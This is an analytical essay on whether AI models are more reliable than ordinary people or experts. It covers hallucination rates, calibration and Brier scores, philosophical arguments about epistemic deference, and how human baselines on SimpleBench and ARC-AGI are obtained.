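# Comparing AI with ordinary people rather than experts as a test of whether to trust its judgment

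## The claim that AI is more reliable than the average person

People often compare AI models with ordinary people, usually to argue that a model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini makes fewer mistakes than most people do, so its users have good reason to believe what it tells them. An ordinary person here means someone without special training in the subject of the question, and an expert means someone whose knowledge or record in that subject is well above most people's. The argument conflates three separate questions: how often a model is right, whether its confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong, and whether a particular user should believe a particular claim it makes.

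In May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, made a widely reported comparison between AI models and people. At a press briefing during Code with Claude, Anthropic's first developer conference, a reporter asked him about hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) quotes him as answering that models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways". Dataconomy's *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do* (2025) noted that he began by saying that it depends how you measure it. His remark covers both how many errors models make and which errors they make, including whether anyone would expect them.

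Amodei offered little evidence for the first half of the claim. According to Madhyamam Online's *AI hallucinates less than humans*, he argued that people in politics, the media and other professions make mistakes too. That is true, but it doesn't show how often people or AI models make them. Business Today also mentioned internal tests in which Claude 3.5 beat human participants on factual quizzes, and linked them to a talk by Amodei at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. But the article appeared on 26 May, and Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, places the fair in June, so those tests are best treated as unconfirmed. Novyny.LIVE's *Anthropic stated that AI models "hallucinate" less than humans* pointed out that most hallucination tests of the time compared models with one another and not with people, so outsiders could not easily check the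 claim.

There is more evidence for the "surprising" half now than there was then. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, presents a Google DeepMind test of 544 prompts that most people can answer without special knowledge. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers grouped the prompts into families of four close variants and ran them repeatedly. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but they got only 80.5% to 92.4% of the families right every time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Across all 18 models tested, nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from visual tasks. The researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models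 had failed it at least once in four tries, so models presumably do better than this on easy questions in general. People also make mistakes on easy tasks, so while these results support the word "surprising", they don't show whether people or models make more mistakes.

There is also some evidence that language models and people make different kinds of errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 620 false answers by language models, some of which the dataset's creators had deliberately provoked. Only one involved a wrongly converted Japanese character, a number with the wrong number of digits, or a wrong unit or period, all typical mistakes by human writers. The models tended to substitute something of the same type, such as one former Japanese prime minister for another. Readers are less likely to notice such a substitution than a price with an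 extra zero, because the wrong name is still plausible.

This matters for trust because users easily catch obvious hallucinations, but false answers that sound convincing can mislead them, as Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) argued a year after Amodei's remark. *Identification of Online Health Information Using Large Pretrained Language Models* provides a small example from a test of four models that are now old. All four correctly rejected the claim that eating too much sugar causes diabetes, but wrongly accepted a claim that the water left over from washing rice is good for beauty care. Their explanations were fluent in both cases, so a reader could not have told from the style which answer was right.

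### Better than which people?

Amodei compared models with "humans", which could mean at least four things: a typical individual (one person picked at random from the public), a crowd judgment (one answer formed from many people's answers, such as their majority or median), the user asking the question, or an expert that user could consult instead.

Whether AI is more reliable than people can depend on which people it is compared with. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a results page from a firm that tests AI models, lists two human scores for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions. Experts with doctorates got 65% right, and skilled people from outside the field got 34% even with access to the web. A model that scored 50% would do better than the skilled outsiders but worse than the experts.

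The same thing happens with everyday questions. In September 2025 President Trump told pregnant women to avoid Tylenol, a common painkiller containing acetaminophen (paracetamol), because of a supposed link with autism. KFF's *Poll* (2025), from a US health policy organisation, then asked adults whether taking the drug in pregnancy can increase the risk of autism in children. Of the 1,334 people sampled (Axios, *Most Americans unsure about Trump Tylenol warning*, 2025), 4% called the claim definitely true, 30% probably true, 30% probably false and 35% definitely false. Michigan Public (2025) reported that no scientific research shows a causal link, and that physicians' groups still describe the drug as the safest of its kind to take in pregnancy, when untreated fever or pain can also be harmful.

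Suppose someone asks a model this question in ten different wordings, and the model rejects the claim in eight of them. (The model's figures are invented.) How does it compare?

- With a typical individual, it wins. About 65% of adults leaned towards "false", and the model gets there 80% of the time.
- With the crowd, it loses. The median answer in the poll was "probably false", so the crowd judgment is right, while the model is wrong in two wordings out of ten.
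- With the user, it depends on who is asking. In the same poll 56% of Republicans thought the claim definitely or probably true, against far fewer Democrats, as KFF reported. The model is a better guide than a randomly chosen Republican and a worse one than a midwife who happens to be using it.
- With an expert, it loses. An obstetrician who follows the research would reject the claim however the patient phrased it, and would also ask whether she has a fever.

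A crowd can be less reliable than an individual. On a yes-or-no question that 65% of people get wrong, the majority answer is wrong, but a person picked at random has a 35% chance of being right.

The human baseline (the score that people obtain, used as a reference point for the model's) also depends on the scoring rule. AONL's *Poll*, a summary of the survey for nurse leaders, mentioned that earlier studies had given mixed results on an association between the drug and autism, and an association is weaker than a cause. One could therefore argue that "probably false" is a good answer, or that only "definitely false" should count. If both answers count, 65% of adults are right, but counting only "definitely false" lowers the figure to 35%, which almost halves the baseline for the same set of responses.

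Claims that AI outperforms "the average person" usually compare it with a typical individual. Someone choosing between a chatbot and a doctor needs to know how the chatbot compares with the doctor, while someone deciding whether to drop their own opinion needs to know how it compares with them. The view that authority is relative to the person deferring would also emphasize this last comparison.

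Models can be held to a standard that doesn't depend on anybody's score. Full Fact, a UK fact-checking charity, wants to hold chatbots to the standards "we expect from people in public life". For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the repeated answers to 22 of those questions by hand. On the more sensitive civic questions, no model repeated the core misinformation, but several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Such an answer can be right for a user in England but wrong for one in Scotland, which is hard to see from an average score.

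### Accuracy, calibration, overconfidence and the Brier score

Any of these comparisons needs a measure, and there are four in common use.

Accuracy is the share of questions that a person or model answers correctly. Someone who gets 80 of 100 questions right has an accuracy of 80%, whether they answered the other 20 incorrectly or left them blank.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If a well-calibrated person gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and 50 with 60% confidence, about 45 of the 90% answers and 30 of the 60% answers will be right.

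Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus accuracy. A person who is 90% confident on average and right 70% of the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Because this is an average, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If someone is 90% confident in half of their answers and gets 80% of those right, and is 60% confident in the other half and gets 70% of those right, their overconfidence is zero even though their calibration is poor.

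The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast probability and what happened, where 1 means that the event occurred and 0 that it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast of 80% for rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The score also works for quiz answers if we treat confidence in an answer as the forecast and the answer being right as the event.

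A hypothetical example shows how the four measures can give different results. Three people each answer 100 questions. Ada is certain of every answer and gets 90 right. Ben is 60% confident in every answer and gets 60 right. Cleo is certain of 60 answers and gets them all right, but is 50% confident in the other 40 and gets 20 of those right.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Brier score |
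|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90% | 100% | 10 points | 0.10 |
| Ben | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Cleo | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.10 |

Ada is accurate but badly calibrated, while Ben is perfectly calibrated but inaccurate. Ada and Cleo have the same Brier score, although Ada gets ten more questions right. Cleo is probably the better source for somebody with access to a library, because her confidence shows which 40 answers to look up, whereas Ada's ten mistakes could be anywhere. Ben's calibration doesn't help anyone decide what to check, because he expresses the same confidence in every answer.

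Real models differ in similar ways. One sign is when they decline to answer, since declining is a crude statement of low confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for a researcher's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. Scoring models by accuracy alone encourages this kind of guessing. OpenAI points out in its accompanying explanation of the same title (2025) that a guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

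OpenAI's own figures on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, show that a model with slightly higher accuracy can give much less reliable answers. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong and declined to answer 52%. When the models did answer, o4-mini was right about 24% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini roughly 46%.

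A model that declines more questions is not always more reliable on the ones it answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,000 specialist questions, with instructions to answer only if confident. It reported accuracy alongside a hallucination rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not get right. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. These figures imply that GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions and Haiku to about 22%. But leaving aside partly correct answers, the answers each model gave were right at nearly the same rate, 44% for GPT-5 and 42% for Haiku.

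Both numbers have improved a great deal since. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and on the revised test it lists a top accuracy of 68%, for Claude Fable 5.1, and a lowest hallucination rate of 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, so different models still lead on the two measures. Argon is not in the top three on the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

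### Three sorts of contested claim

All of these measures assume that somebody knows the right answer. That may not be true when people openly disagree about a claim, and it matters who is disagreeing.

The public sometimes disputes a claim that experts have largely settled. The claim that Tylenol in pregnancy causes autism is close to this. The public is split on it, largely by party, while the major medical groups see no evidence of a causal link. In such cases answers can be checked against the expert view, so it makes sense to ask whether a model is right more often than ordinary people. But if many people are badly wrong, a model can easily do better than they do, and that may show little about how it would compare with a doctor.

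In other cases, experts disagree. If studies of an association between the drug and autism give mixed results, researchers can reasonably differ over whether the association is real and what explains it. There is then no agreed answer to grade a model against, but we can still check whether its confidence matches the evidence. A model that was 99% confident either way would be a poor guide, even if later research happened to prove it right.

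Some disputes persist because people value different things. Two people could agree on every study of an unproven risk in pregnancy and still disagree about how far a health agency should go in warning women, when the warning may leave some of them with untreated pain. Being more accurate than the average person has no clear meaning for that question as a whole, though it does for the factual parts. The same is true of voter ID and asylum support, two of the topics on Full Fact's list. The charity marks chatbots' answers to such questions on balance as well as factual accuracy.

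## Philosophical arguments about when greater reliability justifies deference

The main argument for comparing AI with ordinary people is that someone who asks a model a question usually has other options, such as a friend, a forum, a web search or their own memory, and these are fallible too. If a model makes fewer mistakes than what its users would otherwise rely on, they will end up with more true beliefs by using it, even if it still makes many mistakes.

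Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, argued that people often forget how unimpressive human performance usually is. Debates about whether AI should replace human judgment tend to compare it with an imagined professional at their best, rather than with the real people used in tests. His example was a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, who took 195 questions that physicians had answered on a Reddit forum and put them to ChatGPT 3.5. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22% of the physicians'. When Collins read the answers himself, he was struck by how short and curt the physicians' were, averaging 52 words against 211 for ChatGPT's.

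For someone whose only other option is the forum, a stranger's curt reply is the right comparison for ChatGPT. But the study didn't compare ChatGPT with a patient's own doctor.

The argument also covers only the choice of a source, not what users should do when they already have reasons to think the source's answer is wrong. That is a question of deference, which means adopting a source's judgment, or giving it heavy weight, because of who or what the source is.

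### The track-record argument

The best-known argument for complete deference comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about political authority. Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Lackey sets out both versions and then rejects them in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018).

Raz imagines someone who knows that an authority is right more often than he is on some range of questions. This person makes up his own mind first, then gives the authority's answer some extra weight. When the extra weight changes his mind, he makes mistakes only as often as the authority does, but when he still prefers his own answer, he makes them as often as before. So he can match the authority's accuracy only by adopting its answer every time.

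Suppose a source gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a user gets 70 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they will both be right on 63 questions and both wrong on 3. They will disagree on the other 34, where the source is right 27 times and the user 7 times. A user who always adopts the source's answer gets 90 right, while one who keeps their own answer in a random half of the disagreements gets 80.

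Zagzebski also cites studies in which people do worse than rats. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, rats learn to predict green every time and are right 75% of the time. People predict green only about 75% of the time, so they are right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). She advises people to behave like the rats and always follow a recognised expert.

Raz's argument depends heavily on the assumption that no other relevant information is available. Suppose the user in the example is certain of their own answer in 5 of the 34 disagreements, and right in 4 of those. If they override the source in those 5 cases and defer in the rest, they get 93 questions right, more than the source does. Lackey makes the same objection without numbers, arguing that following an authority except when you know that it is wrong, or when what it tells you is highly doubtful,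 would be better than always following it.

On yes-or-no questions, though, overriding the source improves accuracy only if the user is right more than half the time when they do so. In this example the user is right in only about a fifth of all disagreements, so feeling unconvinced isn't enough reason to override the source.

### Replacing reasons or weighing them

Zagzebski concludes that an authority's belief should replace a person's other reasons for or against a claim, a view philosophers call preemptionism. The person still has those reasons but doesn't use them, just as a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't weigh the law against being in a hurry.

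On the rival total-evidence view, an authority's opinion is one more piece of evidence, often a very strong one, which people should weigh with everything else they know. Lackey thinks this view is always right, and her earlier *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) concluded that we should never believe preemptively. Other critics of preemption are more moderate. Jäger writes in *Epistemic Authority* (2022) that he and Katherine Dormandy both accept it in some circumstances, for example when a person is clueless about the subject and knows that the authority is highly reliable.

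The two views often lead to the same answer. A user who knows only that the source is right 90% of the time and they themselves 70% should side with the source in every disagreement, whether they weigh their own opinion or ignore it. But the views differ on how confident the user should be. Someone who ignores their own opinion will be 90% confident in every answer, yet out of 100 questions, the source is right in 63 of the 66 cases where the two agree (about 95%) and in 27 of the 34 where they disagree (about 79%). Jäger reports a more general argument by Dormandy for weighing one's own opinion, which is that an authority's belief plus an independent reason of one's own usually supports a claim better than the authority's belief alone.

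The gap widens when the user knows something the authority doesn't. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Maria Bocheński, who had to plan a long flight as a trainee pilot. After careful calculations, he chose a route and an altitude of 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining. The instructor knew the journey by heart, but he may never have considered the trainee's reasons, some of which may have been good.

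Preemptionists also need a way to deal with absurd advice. Zagzebski's example is a physician who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. She replies that you would stop regarding the physician as an authority, because you trust your belief about the pills more. Lackey objects that this is just weighing the advice against background knowledge, which preemption was supposed to rule out. Lackey's objection seems right, because people who would drop an authority whenever its advice conflicted badly enough with what they know are using their own reasons even when they defer.

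Preemptionists rightly point out that, in practice, people often weigh evidence badly. Lackey herself describes someone who knows they are poor at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If they check the colleague's verdicts against their own impressions, their bias may lead them to reject the correct ones. Contested claims clearly raise the same problem. People whose party has taken a side on Tylenol and autism may feel certain for reasons that have little to do with the evidence, in which case their certainty is a poor guide to when they should override a better-informed source.

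### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies both views to AI systems that are more reliable than their users. He thinks preemption is especially tempting here, since some narrow systems outperform experts and never get tired, but that the objections to it also become stronger. Users impressed by a system's success may assume it has already taken their own reasons into account. AI that shapes what people see and read can entrench their errors. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with a diagnosis from a system that gives no reasons is left with no understanding of the case.

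Lange's own proposal is that users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- Domain mismatch: the claim lies outside the area in which testing has shown the system to be reliable.
- Undermined reliability: there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- Conflicting authority: a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
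- Novel evidence: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

He presents this as a total-evidence view, but a user who finds that none of the four applies simply defers, which is nearly what a preemptionist would recommend.

The conditions are easiest to apply to narrow systems. A program that reads chest X-rays has a fairly clear domain, but a chatbot will answer questions about almost anything, and its average score on a broad test doesn't show which subjects it handles well. People who applied the first condition strictly would rarely defer to a chatbot. Lange more or less accepts this. He expects few current systems to qualify easily, and his best examples are medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation. Novel evidence is easier to handle with a chatbot than with an X-ray program. For example, a pregnant woman who asks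 about Tylenol without mentioning her fever can add that fact and ask again.

Lange also claims that AI systems lack the signs that help people notice when an authority is failing. Human experts may contradict themselves, make logical errors or break the rules of their field, but AI systems, he writes, show no hesitation, self-doubt or accessible reasoning. He doesn't test this claim, and it is too strong for current chatbots. Some models often decline to answer, which is a kind of hesitation. Anyone who asked DeepSeek-V3 about a birthday more than once would have had a warning, because its answers changed. Rewording an easy question can also reveal a problem, as Google DeepMind found in its test.

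But a single fluent answer may contain no such sign. A model can name the wrong former prime minister in a normal sentence. Declining to answer is also an unreliable sign, as the comparison of Claude 4.5 Haiku with GPT-5 showed. And a model can repeat the same mistake however often someone asks. A weaker version of Lange's claim therefore seems right: chatbots do show signs of failure, but users often have to look for them, and experiments are needed to find out whether users do so.

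Other people can look for a chatbot's errors on a user's behalf. Someone in Scotland who has read Full Fact's findings about local rules has evidence of a recurring error. Under Lange's conditions, that evidence is a reason to check a chatbot's answer about such rules, even if the answer looks fine.

### Authority, expertise and the choice between experts

Lange takes his definition of authority from Jäger, for whom authority is always relative to a person. A source is an authority for you in some subject if it is in a much better position than you are to find the truth there, and you correctly believe this. In Jäger's fuller version, the source must also be able and willing to help you reach your goals. Someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time, because the difference is too small.

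Expertise is different from authority. Jäger quotes Alvin Goldman's definition, on which an expert must have more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people do, as well as a very substantial number of true beliefs about it. A grandmother who can explain how fish breathe may be an authority for her grandchild without being an expert on fish. An expert who can't explain anything to outsiders may be no help to them, and so not an authority for them in Jäger's fuller sense.

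Showing that a model beats the average person does not establish that it is an expert, or that it is an authority for everyone who uses it. Beating the average person meets at most the comparative half of Goldman's definition of an expert, since the average person may know very little about the subject. The model is also an authority only for people who know much less than it does, which may not include a midwife who asks it about pregnancy.

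Even people who should defer may not know to whom. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice who can't judge the subject directly can choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: each expert's arguments, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He was wary of counting supporters, who may all be repeating one person, though Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes the general principle behind this. The more pessimistic *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices can't settle the issue themselves, because experts' training gives them too great an advantage, and recommends giving up the problem as he framed it.

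How well a chatbot argues is an especially weak guide to whether to trust it. Goldman thought a novice might learn something from seeing which expert handles objections better, and Lackey suggests choosing advisers partly by how clearly they explain things and how open-minded they are. But a language model can explain false claims clearly and patiently, as the older models did when they recommended rice water for beauty care.

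Track records are more promising, because testers can put thousands of questions to a model and check the answers. *Of Opaque Oracles* uses AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, to argue that scientists can rely on an opaque system without the kind of trust they place in colleagues. But checking answers works only if somebody knows the right ones. Lackey quotes Sarah McGrath's point that experts are easiest to identify when we have an independent, uncontroversial check on who gets things right, and that we have no such check for moral questions.

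Goldman's distinction between primary and secondary questions helps a little here. Whether acetaminophen in pregnancy affects the risk of autism is a primary question. What the studies found and how leading researchers have assessed them are secondary questions, and people can often agree on those even when they dispute the primary one. A model could therefore reliably report the state of the evidence on a contested claim without reliably judging whether the claim is true.

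Philosophers also disagree about whether AI resembles a human expert. In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems* (2026), Eloïse Boisseau denies that AI systems deserve the same blind trust as human experts just because laypeople can't follow the reasoning of either. She criticizes a common analogy that treats both as black boxes. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori reply that the analogy is meant to show only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They find her objections unsuccessful and suggest that AI may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

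The earlier *Experts or Authorities* (2024) took a stricter view, arguing that expertise requires understanding and that AI systems lack it, but that a person who uses one well can form a hybrid with it that counts as an expert. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) prefers to treat AI systems as if they were human witnesses, without claiming that they are.

For someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot, how AI is classified may matter less than it seems. Even if Majszak and Sartori are right that AI can be an authority, users still need to know on which questions. The same is true of instruments and experts, since a fever thermometer can't measure the temperature of an oven and a good cardiologist may know little about skin.

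### Whether average reasoning can be a norm

So far, ordinary people have served only as a benchmark, with correctness judged against the truth. Some philosophers have given ordinary reasoning a larger role. In the 1970s, psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported that people make systematic errors in logic and probability. L. Jonathan Cohen replied in a 1981 article in Behavioral and Brain Sciences, where he asked whether experiments could demonstrate human irrationality at all. The journal published the article with responses from Kahneman, Tversky and many others.

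Cohen's answer was no. He argued that the rules of good reasoning ultimately rest on ordinary people's intuitions about which inferences are acceptable, once we have made those intuitions consistent. A theory of people's underlying ability to reason, their competence, has to rest on the same intuitions, so the competence and the rules must match. Linguists treat grammar similarly. English speakers make slips, but it would be odd to claim that their underlying grasp of English grammar is wrong. Cohen attributed the errors in the experiments to illusions, lack of education or intelligence, or psychologists' use of the wrong rules.

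Stephen Stich, one of the respondents, and Richard Nisbett had already argued against this kind of view in 1980. Many people believe that black is more likely to come up after a run of reds at roulette. This is the gambler's fallacy, and some people still accept it after thinking about it. Stich and Nisbett even found it in a nineteenth-century logic textbook. If considered intuitions set the rules, the fallacy would be good reasoning for the people who accept it, which is hard to believe.

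Edward Stein's *Without Good Reason* (1996) argued instead that when we work out how people ought to reason, we should consult mathematics, science and philosophy as well as everyday intuitions. The resulting rules may differ from people's actual competence, so how rational people are remains an open, partly empirical question.

In 2000, Keith Stanovich and Richard West examined individual differences and found that performance was correlated across many tasks, which would not be expected if errors were only random slips. People with higher scores on tests of cognitive ability also gave the textbook answer more often. Stanovich and West took this as some evidence that the textbook answer was right and the typical one wrong. On a few problems the pattern disappeared or reversed, which made them more willing to question the textbook answer there.

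None of this makes the average score a standard of good reasoning. Even Cohen defended an idealised competence, free of slips and illusions, and would not have treated the typical answer in an experiment as correct. Intuitions matter even less for factual claims, because whether a painkiller causes autism doesn't depend on how anyone reasons. So a model that beats the average person may have beaten a very low benchmark.

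### From an average to a particular claim

A model can also be right more often than a person on average and still be less reliable on the question at hand. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of questions are of type A, which a model gets right 98% of the time and a person 75%. The other 20% are of type B, which the model gets right 40% of the time and the person 80%. The table shows how four policies would turn out.

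| Policy | Right on type A | Right on type B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use own answer | 75% | 80% | 76% |
| Always defer to the model | 98% | 40% | 86.4% |
| Toss a coin to decide whether to defer | 86.5% | 60% | 81.2% |
| Defer on type A only | 98% | 80% | 94.4% |

The model answers 86.4% of the questions correctly and the person 76%, so someone who can't tell the types apart should defer to the model every time, as Raz and Zagzebski would recommend. But deferring on a type B question halves that person's chance of being right, from 80% to 40%. Someone who can tell the types apart can defer on all but the type B questions and get 94.4% right, more than either the model or the person alone.

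This person needs to identify the type of question correctly roughly 70% of the time to do better than always deferring. This assumes that they are equally good at identifying A and B, and that the questions they misjudge are otherwise no harder than the rest. At 60%, they would get about 84% of the questions right, slightly less than if they had always deferred to the model. Selective deference can therefore make people less accurate if they overestimate their ability to spot the model's weak points.

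The model's overall lead also depends on the mix of questions. If more than about 37% of the questions someone asks are of type B, they do better by ignoring the model altogether, even though its accuracy on each type hasn't changed. They would not learn this from a test with few type B questions.

A single question belongs to many types at once. The Tylenol question is about medicine, pregnancy, a recent news story and a president's claim. A model might do well on medical questions in general and worse on claims that have just become political. Its overall lead over the average person would then be a reason to defer only if we knew nothing more specific, and its record on similar claims would be a much better guide.

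## Reasoning tests and how their human scores are obtained

People who claim that a model reasons better than the average person usually cite a test that comes with a human score. Anyone with access to the model can rerun the test on it, but the human score often comes from one small study and depends heavily on how the researchers ran it.

### How a human baseline is made

To obtain human scores on reasoning tests, many researchers hire crowd workers, who do small online jobs through services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Others pay members of the public to come to a testing centre, or ask students and colleagues to take the test. Researchers may label both crowd workers and doctoral students "human" in a table of results, although the two groups' scores can be far apart.

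Pay affects how hard people try. In one study of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, crowd workers got $10 for attempting five puzzles, plus $1 if they solved one that the researchers picked at random. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that they paid people who attempted its harder successor $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. The essay *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the second scheme rewards people for skipping hard puzzles, because the session has a time limit but no fixed number of puzzles.

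Few people will sit through a whole test, so researchers often give each person a sample of the questions. They may also drop questions that too few people solved, which raises the human score.

Researchers then combine the answers, and the same answers can produce very different human baselines depending on the method. Suppose five people try the same ten puzzles. Three people solve each of the first six puzzles, and two solve each of the other four. That makes 26 correct answers out of 50, so the average person scores 52%. If a puzzle counts as solved when a majority gets it right, the human score is 60%. If the best individual's score is used, it might be 70%. If a puzzle counts as solved when at least two people get it right, the score is 100%. Other human scores, including the public's in forecasting contests, depend on the same choices.

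Readers can tell these figures apart only if researchers explain how they obtained them. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and models, even though claims of "super-human" performance are common. They drew on research into measurement and AI evaluation to recommend a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline.

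*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, shows what good documentation can include. Under the standard, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. If the human figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's, they should explain why.

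### SimpleBench and its nine people

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test that people with a high-school education should find fairly easy. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes 213 six-option questions about space, time and social situations, including some trick questions. A model's score is its average over five attempts at every question. The human baseline of 83.7% comes from a "small sample of nine participants", according to SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*.

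For a long time, every model scored well below the human baseline. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the top model on SimpleBench in November 2025 with 76.4%. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, reached 81.9%. Models first passed the baseline in September 2026. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), which records the leaderboard on 8 September, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. The standard GPT-6 Astra scored 83.6%, 0.1 points below the human score.

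So the best models have passed the human score, but it is less clear that they have passed the average person. According to Tabbit, each of the nine people answered 25 randomly selected questions, which makes 225 answers. If we treat the answers as independent, the standard error of the human score is

√(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 4.8 points either way. The data therefore fit any true average from about 79% to 88.5%, a range that includes both leading models' scores. To get the margin below Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points, the researchers would have needed about 620 answers, from 25 people instead of nine.

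Even this is too optimistic, because people differ in how good they are at such questions, and we learn less about the public from 25 answers by one person than from one answer by each of 25 people. Suppose, for illustration, that people's underlying scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. With nine people, the margin grows to nearly 10 points either way, so the true average could be anywhere from about 74% to 93%.

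The nine were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, so they were not a random sample of the public either. The researchers did not control for general reasoning ability. A larger sample chosen in the same way would have a smaller margin of error but the same bias.

SimpleBench also has only about one human answer per question, with 225 answers covering 213 questions. That is too few to work out a crowd judgment or to tell whether a question that one person got wrong is hard for people in general.

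Testing nine people was enough to show that o1-preview, which scored 42 points lower, did worse than people on these questions, but nine is too few to rank people against today's best models.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The ARC-AGI tests began in 2019 with a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, and their designers meant them to be easy for people and hard for AI.

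The best-known human score on ARC-AGI-1, 98%, comes from one person. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the private puzzles, which the organisers keep secret for competitions. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle. Chollet and colleagues associate such scores with people at the higher end of the intelligence range.

Crowd workers did much worse in *H-ARC* (2024), which tested 1,729 people recruited online on the public ARC puzzles. They averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the harder evaluation puzzles. But ten people tried each puzzle, with three attempts each, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person.

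The human score on ARC-AGI-1 could therefore be 64%, 98% or nearly 99%, depending on whether it refers to a typical crowd worker, one very capable individual or at least one person in a group of ten. The puzzles also differed, but this probably favoured the crowd workers, who were given the public evaluation puzzles. Chollet and colleagues note that these have generally proved easier than the private ones.

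ARC-AGI-2's official human score is 100% because Chollet and colleagues discarded every puzzle that would have lowered it. They tested 407 people in a conference room and kept a puzzle only if at least two of them had solved all or part of it within two attempts.

Puzzles can pass the rule even when individual scores are quite low. If nine people each have a 50% chance of solving any given puzzle, about 98% of the puzzles will be solved by at least two of them. Even a puzzle that each person has only a one-in-nine chance of solving has roughly a 26% chance of passing.

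*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates that the average tester solved about half of the puzzles they tried, based on a chart of the semi-private set, which the leaderboard uses to score models. On average, nine or ten people tried each puzzle in this set and about 4.8 solved it, a success rate of 53% or less. Chollet and colleagues report higher rates of 62%, 66% and 75%, but for wider collections of puzzles. The essay attributes the 75% largely to the public training set, where the designers had put puzzles that most people solved easily.

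These participants could probably have scored higher than their average of about half. Chollet and colleagues counted any look at a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who glanced at a hard puzzle and moved on was counted as failing it. The essay also suggests that some puzzles have more than one reasonable answer. Still, the average, unlike the official 100%, describes how a typical participant did on the day.

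In May 2025 the best models scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.2 later reached 52.9%, about level with the average tester, at $1.90 per puzzle. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. All three scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, which scores 49.3% on ARC-AGI-2, is now a closer match for the average tester.

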